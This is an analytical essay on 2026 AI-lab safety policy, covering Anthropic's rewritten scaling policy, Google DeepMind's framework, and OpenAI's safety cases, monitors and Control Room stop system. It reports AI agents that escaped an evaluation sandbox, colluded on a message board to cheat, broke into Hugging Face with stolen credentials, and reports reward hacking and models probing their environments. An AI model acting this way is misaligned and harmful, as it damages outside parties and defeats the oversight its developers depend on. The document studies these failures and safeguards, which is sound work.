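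A Risk Report sets out what Anthropic's models can do, how they tend to behave, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. The company must also explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. If it argues that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, it must still acknowledge a high level of risk across the industry and report what it has done to warn the public. This requires more candor than the earlier policy did, but no finding in a Risk Report obliges Anthropic to stop.

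The reports cover every model available to the public, and some that only Anthropic's staff use. They cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that carries out large-scale research fully autonomously. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses risks of this kind well beyond any it has already analysed in public, but it can keep using the model during that time. An internal model doesn't qualify if its only new danger is biological, or if it is still in training and nobody has put it to use.

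The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide what it means for development. If the case for going ahead rests largely on comparisons with rivals, they need the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions.

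About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic promises to investigate these reports, correct any breaches it confirms and tell the board if there is a material safety risk, but it says only that it "may" tell the public. No outsider can impose a penalty under the policy.

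The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that would find more ways round its biological-weapons safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company achieved this on 6 October, nearly three months early. Another goal, more directly relevant to training, is to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour and training data that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models.

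The Roadmap gives staff a reason to finish work that could otherwise wait, and the public can see whether they have finished it. But Anthropic can miss a goal and continue training. It has promised to "strive to avoid" lowering goals just because it cannot reach them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised the Risk Reports for revealing facts that were embarrassing or alarming for the companies. He worried that a company less willing to disclose such facts could easily satisfy a reporting rule with an uninformative document. The reports have worked so far partly because Anthropic chose to be candid, and the policy does little to ensure that it will be candid when the findings are more damaging.

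### The dispute over the withdrawn pledge

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. It says a company that stops removes only its own contribution to the risk, while losing access to the most advanced models for safety research and much of its influence over the industry. In Anthropic's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument holds only if rivals would continue regardless and the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it.

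Critics replied that a binding promise is meant to hold even when it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited the company with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, which would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. In the second part, he objected that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself if enough depends on the answer.

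Some evidence suggests that the old policy was beginning to constrain Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out a model having crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level work. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. If a model had, Anthropic would have had to produce a detailed case on the risks of misalignment, which would have been demanding, but it would not have had to pause.

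The stronger claim, that Anthropic dropped the pledge to escape an imminent halt, therefore goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". No pause had begun when the company gave up the promise, and it did so based on a prediction about its rivals.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable protections. The policy's text therefore made the pledge conditional, but the company's more prominent summaries, with their commitment "not to train or deploy", made it sound firmer.

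Karnofsky (2024) had defended revisable commitments before the dispute, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared early safety frameworks to the first release of a product, which a company tries out and improves as it finds problems. He thought rigorous standards could take decades to develop, and suggested that critics look at how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they settled open questions. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and supported the rewrite. His comparison works well for testing intervals and evaluation methods, where experience shows what is practical, but less well for a promise to stop, because other people plan around such a promise and lose something when the company withdraws it.

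The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) narrowly sided with Anthropic in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI preferred that Anthropic be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it would not keep, and thought the new policy's overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied it and how other companies reacted.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for dangers that any company's model could cause, such as widespread help with weapons. Like OpenAI's clause on rival releases, it is much less persuasive when applied to accidents during a company's own training runs.

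### What Anthropic did to training in 2026

The first known intervention came in February, while Anthropic was training the then-unreleased Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes signs of reward hacking, or earning rewards by fooling the training process instead of doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the tasks to prevent it from relearning them.

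The supply of tasks was a larger problem. In reinforcement learning, each task comes with an environment, which includes the software the model can use and a way to score its work. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but people had to examine each case, and the faults accumulated. Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs. It tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is really doing.

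In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month but continued training. Staff rebuilt the software behind the environments and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use, for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could cheat. Flagged environments could return to use only after repair and fresh approval. Even under the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

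The third intervention came after Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. The company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for pre-release models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported the pause. In the meantime, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape or probe the test environment. It had to adapt the version used in training so that the model would not learn to evade it. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

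*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* contrasts these measures with the far broader halt that pause campaigners want, but suggests that stopping high-risk environments probably cost much more than pausing cyber evaluations. Anthropic has not published the cost of stopping those environments.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some reason to think checking training environments matters for safety. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found vulnerable to cheating. They then tested it in simulated incidents, with another AI model simulating the computers it attacked. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other companies' simulated systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave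 as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

The comparison with the untrained version makes a causal link plausible, but the researchers used a much higher concentration of faulty tasks than an ordinary run would, and everything happened in simulation. Anthropic suspects, but has not shown, that the remaining faults in its environments contributed to its real incidents. If Anthropic is right, some of the most useful safety work can happen before a run begins, when there is no model to test but staff can inspect the tasks it will learn from.

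The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of the three interventions. Version 2.2, in force until 24 February, tied its safeguards to thresholds for weapons and AI research and had no rule on reward hacking. Version 3 has no such rule either, and its commitments to delay are about competition over highly capable models. Anthropic's account of the interventions does not cite the policy as a reason for them. Anthropic can pause whenever it wishes under the policy, as it clarified in April after readers found version 3's wording unclear. At most, the policy would have required Anthropic to report some of the changes afterwards, if they departed from protections described in a Risk Report.

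Anthropic also took steps to secure its model weights, again without a formal trigger under its policy. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and moved some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to related work. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights.

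In November Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from that month to January. Mathur reported that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before the run, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was building highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to assess major algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

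This is hard to reconcile with the reasons Anthropic gave in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a run by at least six weeks on its own initiative. A short delay with a planned end is easier to accept than an open-ended one, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the episode shows that a frontier company can set a safety condition for starting a run and accept a delay to meet it. Anthropic could put such a condition into its policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's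 October Roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of development, though a proposal for public policy would not necessarily bind Anthropic itself.

### Google DeepMind's move from intervals to deployments

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. In the 2024 version, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Each test had an alert threshold set below the critical level, so that a model that stayed below the threshold in one test should not reach the critical level before the next.

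Google DeepMind described this schedule only as an aim, and did not expect to have the framework fully in place until early 2025. That February, it published a second version without the numbers. It now intended to test its most powerful models regularly and, "where appropriate", to assess the likelihood of dangerous abilities before and during training. This wording closely resembles that of the Seoul commitments and has the same weakness.

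The third version, from September 2025, extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that had reached the critical levels for AI research. A safety case is a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, and Google DeepMind already reviewed one before releasing a model that had reached a relevant critical level. The framework covers these internal deployments because a model that can do advanced research may speed up the development of more dangerous ones before any customer has it. Anthropic includes internal models in its Risk Reports for much the same reason.

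Google DeepMind's approach implies a review before staff use the model on a large scale, while Anthropic may publish its analysis after such use has started. Anthropic does, however, explain its reasoning publicly, which an internal review at Google DeepMind does not guarantee. Neither rule clearly covers a model that is still learning in a training environment. A model can learn to attack computers there before anyone decides to use it for research, and Google DeepMind had already dropped the testing intervals that might have revealed this.

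Neither company's framework requires an assessment before a training run starts. Anthropic's version 3.4 has the Responsible Scaling Officer approve "relevant" development decisions on the basis of risk assessments, but it doesn't require an assessment to be completed before a run begins. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework let the company decide whether to assess a model before training. Amodei has proposed stricter legislation, which Mathur reported would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training a new frontier model.

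## The Hugging Face incident: harm from a model not meant for release

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A check at release would therefore not have prevented the breach, and any protection had to come from the parts of the Preparedness Framework that apply before release.

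### The intrusion and its discovery

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find a flaw in software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer. The company wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it left off the filters that stop customers from using its products for cyberattacks. Each agent was a copy of a model with its own task, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They escaped the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software it relied on.

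The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another on an internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decide that they need not stop it |
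| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service; they rebuild it and resume cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads its staff to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly attributes the intrusion to its models |
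| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the joint investigation that produced these figures, by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest mainly to the research model. They took no payment and read the agents' raw reasoning,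 but they had agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, so their work cannot confirm what OpenAI has said about its safeguards or the extent of the damage.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud and messaging systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data into public datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services without permission. By 19 July, they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

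None of this improved the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already found the correct answer by cheating. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. The difficulty of the test contributed too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board.

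The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" in its first announcement, but explained a week later that it was an internal prototype "never intended for public release". The correction is important for judging the framework because a model intended for release would eventually have faced a full review, whereas an internal model would face one only if OpenAI decided that some other clause covered it.

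### Which clauses covered the research model

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was in force at the time.

| What the framework required | Whether it applied to the research model |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse before external deployment | No, because OpenAI did not plan to release it |
| High security controls during development | Probably, though OpenAI's accounts of the incident give the model no rating |
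| Safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment | Disputed |
| Tests of a checkpoint during development | Only if OpenAI forecast a severe risk |
| A halt to development at the Critical level | Only after a Critical finding, and OpenAI has announced none for this model |
| A review of safeguards if evidence shows that they are not working | Arguably from late May, but with no deadline |

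The case for applying the framework was strongest for its security controls. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity and described the research model as even more capable. For High models, OpenAI required on-call staff to detect and respond to security incidents rapidly, at any hour. On 27 June, on-call staff responded and established that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the staff let the run continue. The framework did not specify what model behaviour should make them stop a test.

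In February, before the incident, critics accused OpenAI of omitting misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued that this defence could not work for agents that had operated on their own for days.

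Johnson is right about autonomy, but OpenAI could still argue that the model was not in large-scale internal deployment, even with more than a thousand copies running, because it was being tested and only a few researchers otherwise used it. Another passage of the framework, on long-range autonomy, is less favourable to OpenAI. It lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response whenever a model is High or Critical in any category, and doesn't mention the scale of deployment. But these reports are part of the procedure for approving deployments, so the passage doesn't settle whether testing counts as deployment.

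The research model might also have been in scope as a major internal agent if it substantially advanced the frontier of capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI's technical report describes how the group oversaw the company's response, but does not report a decision on whether the research model had been in scope before the breach.

### Whether the model had reached Critical

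Several outside experts thought the halt should have applied. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that the model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical definition, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the model did not meet it, OpenAI needed to explain the threshold. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. It later designated Astra as its first Critical model, which implies that it had not found the research model to be Critical.

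The case for Critical rests mainly on the definition's second route, a new attack strategy carried out from start to finish against well-defended targets. OpenAI concluded in its own technical report that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The fact that hundreds of agents did this together is not a very convincing objection, even though the definition refers to "a model". Under the framework, testers should give a model the best available tools and set-up, and here the copies had organised their own cooperation.

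The first route is harder to establish because it requires working exploits "of all severity levels" for unknown flaws in many critical systems. Johnson thought a plain reading favoured Critical, but acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not include the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The wording could support either conclusion, and the framework leaves the decision to the company.

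Even a correct and prompt finding would probably have come too late, because the harm occurred while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, one of the tests it used to learn how dangerous its models were. A halt that depends on a test's results cannot protect outsiders from harm during that test. Only a forecast could have triggered stricter safeguards in advance, and Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI stopped all work on the model in response to the incident, but only on 25 July, twelve days after the intrusion had ended.

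### What OpenAI was monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors covered many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and a large majority of its employees' use of coding agents. They left out the ExploitGym evaluations and some of the other training and inference in which models used tools. OpenAI told reporters that it had concentrated on the "highest risk workloads" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

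There was some logic to this, because a coding agent working inside the company can reach sensitive systems by design, while a test environment is meant to be sealed. But it left the evaluations dependent on isolation, and when that failed, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. Ordinary security tools did raise alerts, including the one on 27 June, but they detected unusual network activity and could not show what the agents were trying to do.

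It is less clear how closely OpenAI monitored the research model's training. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that frontier reinforcement learning runs had been one of its two main monitoring priorities. Eight days later, the technical report described the earlier monitoring as focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". OpenAI has not said whether it monitored the runs that produced this model.

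Whether monitors were running matters because the behaviour developed during training. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that agents had probed restricted parts of their environment increasingly often during one training run, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, so training reinforced it. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program copied the original instead and received a high reward. Either monitors were running and did not alert anyone to the trend in time, or they were not running and the gap in coverage extended from testing into training.

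OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had trained the monitors to recognise these kinds of behaviour after studying the incident, and a new kind might be harder to catch. The alert would also have needed a better response than earlier ones received. The team that saw the message board in late May did not make its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act as well as to notice. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

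The safeguards OpenAI developed for its released models might also have helped, but it had not extended them to the more capable model it was testing. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had good reason to remove the filters that block hacking requests, since it was measuring hacking ability, but it is less clear why the test also needed to omit instructions to stay within bounds.

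### Anthropic's incidents and the difference between testing and training

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own evaluations, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly configured it with an open connection. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that one model published a malicious software package to a real public registry, and that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

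These models did not have to break out of anything, and checking the network settings before each test could have prevented the harm. But the models' behaviour also mattered. The oldest continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

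OpenAI's case involved a deeper failure, because the agents defeated the isolation and had learned some of the relevant behaviors in training. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a much smaller event on 13 May is more direct evidence about training. An agent in a training experiment could not find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face using an access token that one of the platform's users had accidentally made public. OpenAI reported no damage, but a model in training had used an outsider's credentials without permission two months before the breach that made the problem public.

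### How far the evidence reaches

The incident shows that a model can harm people outside a laboratory before anyone releases it. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so the evidence for the break-in does not rest on OpenAI's word alone. This partly answers the suspicion that the company was advertising its models' power. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, and OpenAI's explanations of how the behaviour arose still rest on its own analysis.

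The damage was far below the framework's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes Hugging Face's losses and OpenAI's other costs, but these would have to be thousands of times larger than the computing bill to reach the threshold. A company could therefore fully comply with a framework limited to catastrophic risk and still have an accident of this size.

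Treating the breach as a sign that catastrophe is close requires a further inference. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents declined to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Others were easily persuaded. One paused over whether it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

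OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The events of May make it look less exceptional, because the first agents to misuse the internal service were doing ordinary training tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet, that depended on files they could not reach. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot easily keep such faults out of large-scale training. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued soon after the disclosure that few people seemed ready to accept what the incident implied.

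The limited damage is also weak evidence that OpenAI had the situation under control. The agents targeted Hugging Face almost entirely for help with the test, and Hugging Face's staff and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came six days later and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own network.

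## OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement learning runs

After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI began writing rules for training as well as for release. On 18 August 2026, it announced stricter isolation and monitoring for reinforcement learning. On 28 September, it published guidelines for documenting the safety of a frontier run before continuing it, and on 18 November, it described the safety reviews a model must pass between research and release. These rules are the most detailed attempt by an AI company to extend safety assessment to training. OpenAI took the idea for the documents from the safety cases that engineers write in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

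### How a safety case works

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument about a given context. The context matters because evidence that a model is safe in a sealed computing cluster does not show that it is safe with internet access.

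Suppose a developer wants to start a reinforcement learning run in which a model practises writing software. The main claim of the safety case might be that the run will not damage any computer outside the company. The setting would include the model, its tasks and tools, the cluster, and the length of the run. The developer then divides the main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would detect it if it did, and staff could stop it before it caused damage. The evidence might consist of attempted break-outs, a replay of an earlier incident, and timed drills.

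A critic of a safety case can question a piece of evidence, or accept all the smaller claims and show that the main one could still be false. A plain list of safeguards is harder to dispute in this way, because the company has explained what precautions it took but not why they should be enough.

A developer also has to explain how the safeguards work together. For example, if containment fails in 1 run in 100 and monitors miss 1 escape in 10, an undetected escape would happen in 1 run in 1,000, provided the two failures are unrelated. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding what it is doing. If monitors miss half of such escapes, the figure rises to 1 in 200.

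*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. A safety case is harder to write for a training run than for a release, because testers can examine the model that customers will use before it is released, but the model that a run will produce does not exist yet. The developer must use the starting checkpoint, results from smaller or earlier runs, the training tasks and the containment system to predict how the model will change.

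The prediction may be wrong, so the developer also needs to decide in advance what would invalidate the case. For example, if a checkpoint is much better at hacking than expected, earlier tests of the sandbox against a weaker model are no longer good evidence. OpenAI wants documentation before a developer continues a run, which could mean renewing the case partway through.

### The rules of August 2026

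OpenAI responded to the July incident by immediately pausing any work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards and the model's behaviour in smaller runs.

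OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, like the one that agents had taken over before the breach, and required stronger sandboxes for workloads that run code written by a model. It also redesigned its network controls so that gaining control of one workload or service is not enough to reach the internet.

In the new monitoring, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another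 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

That last rule puts the burden of proof on those who want a run to continue. After the alert of 27 June, staff let a test run continue. Under this rule, they would have had to pause it if they were still unsure after half an hour.

OpenAI roughly estimated that monitors use 20 per cent as much inference compute as the agents they monitor, though this varies a lot between workloads. The overhead for the whole run is lower, because a run also uses compute to adjust the model. If the agents' inference made up 70 per cent of a run's compute before monitoring, monitoring would add 14 per cent to the total, which is substantial for a company competing on speed but hardly prohibitive.

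The August announcement was less definite about alignment. OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and described work on rewarding honesty and discouraging models from exploiting flaws in their tasks. But it did not say how much evidence a run would need to continue.

### What the September guidelines ask a developer to show

The guidelines of 28 September cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI presented them as initial best practices, invited feedback and expected to revise them.

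On alignment, a developer should show that the run will not reward the model for misbehaving. OpenAI recommends that AI agents and human reviewers check the training data, and that developers adjust the graders, which score the model's work, to penalise attempts to cheat. Developers should also study what went wrong in earlier runs. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists further measures from the guidelines, including worst-case stress tests and backtesting, which generally means trying a method on past cases to see whether it would have given the right answer.

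Two of the recommendations are meant to keep the evidence trustworthy. The first is that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and not proceed if the rate exceeds set thresholds. The second is that they prevent automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.

The developer should show that the sandbox, the surrounding research systems and the outer network would contain the model during training. OpenAI recommends having checkpoints from frontier runs attack these barriers repeatedly, and fixing any gaps they find. The attacks should cover every service the model could reach during training, even a stored copy of web pages. A developer should analyse the safety of such an exercise before starting it, which is sensible because the July breach also began as a test of hacking ability.

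OpenAI wants live monitoring with high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of real incidents. A priority alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should also store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which gives investigators a reliable record.

### Who can stop a run under the guidelines

OpenAI also recommends procedures for the people who decide on a run. One is a written dissent in the form of a pre-mortem, in which participants assume that a plan has failed and explain how. This gives staff a legitimate way to raise doubts before the company commits itself. Its effect on decisions depends on what the people approving the run must do with the objections.

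Those people include the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Thezvi regards each of them as having a veto, since a run needs the approval of all three. This would be a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which only advises. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to block a run is not limited to one level of management.

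Other recommendations concern audits, openness within the company, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier checkpoint. After a misalignment incident, the developer should find the root cause, examine how it detected the problem, and publish the results. Staff should escalate more serious incidents further up the company.

Thezvi would prefer a broader definition of an incident that includes any attempt by a model to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Counting only successful escapes would make it harder to learn from failures, because better containment would make a company's record look cleaner even while its models tried to escape more often.

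He was also uneasy about relying on a list of known risks. He thought full adoption of the guidelines would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it stood, but that even full compliance would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI published the guidelines during a pause in its own training. On 20 September, a research model in training had exploited a network misconfiguration and reached a chatbot on the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

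The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and OpenAI acknowledged that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert had the highest priority, as an escape to the internet presumably should, the August rule gave staff 30 minutes to clear it, so they took about two hours too long.

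OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* calls this the company's second pause in three months and reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

Unlike the July breach, this escape happened during a training run and after OpenAI had introduced its new safeguards. Containment failed, but monitoring worked quickly. The slowest part was the human decision, which better detection would not have sped up. The episode also suggests that an unreliable automatic stop can be harmful, because people may assume that nothing is seriously wrong if it hasn't triggered.

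### Control Room and the time it takes to stop a model

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job gets a unique ID. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After a stop order, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because it is more centralised and uniform than experiment code, which researchers often change.

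If Control Room breaks down, the research models produce no output until it is working again. At launch, this rule covered all research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that OpenAI also searches continuously for models running outside the system.

A stop takes at most 35 seconds after a person or an automated monitor orders it, because the system briefly stores permissions to cope with the number of requests. If OpenAI used all the time allowed by its August rules, it would take 30 minutes to issue an alert, 30 minutes to check it and 35 seconds to stop the job, so the stop would account for about 1 per cent of the total. OpenAI hopes to reduce the stopping time to zero, but this would make little difference unless the company also detects problems and decides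 on them faster. In severe cases, OpenAI lets the monitoring model stop a run without waiting for a person, which could remove most of the 30 minutes allowed for checking the alert.

The stop applies only to the model. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the rest of the research job may keep running, although it can get no further output from the model. Containment still has to limit what the software still running can do.

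A company that gives monitors this power must also handle false alarms. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks in a day and attempt to escape in 10 of them. A monitor that catches all 10 attempts but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks will raise about 110 alerts, about 100 of them false. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take about 55 hours of staff time a day. Automated investigators can filter out many alerts before a person sees them, but each filter could also discard a real incident. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alarms led to interventions or how many jobs it has stopped. According to Clubic, no independent body had published a verification of the system when it launched.

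### Replaying the July incident

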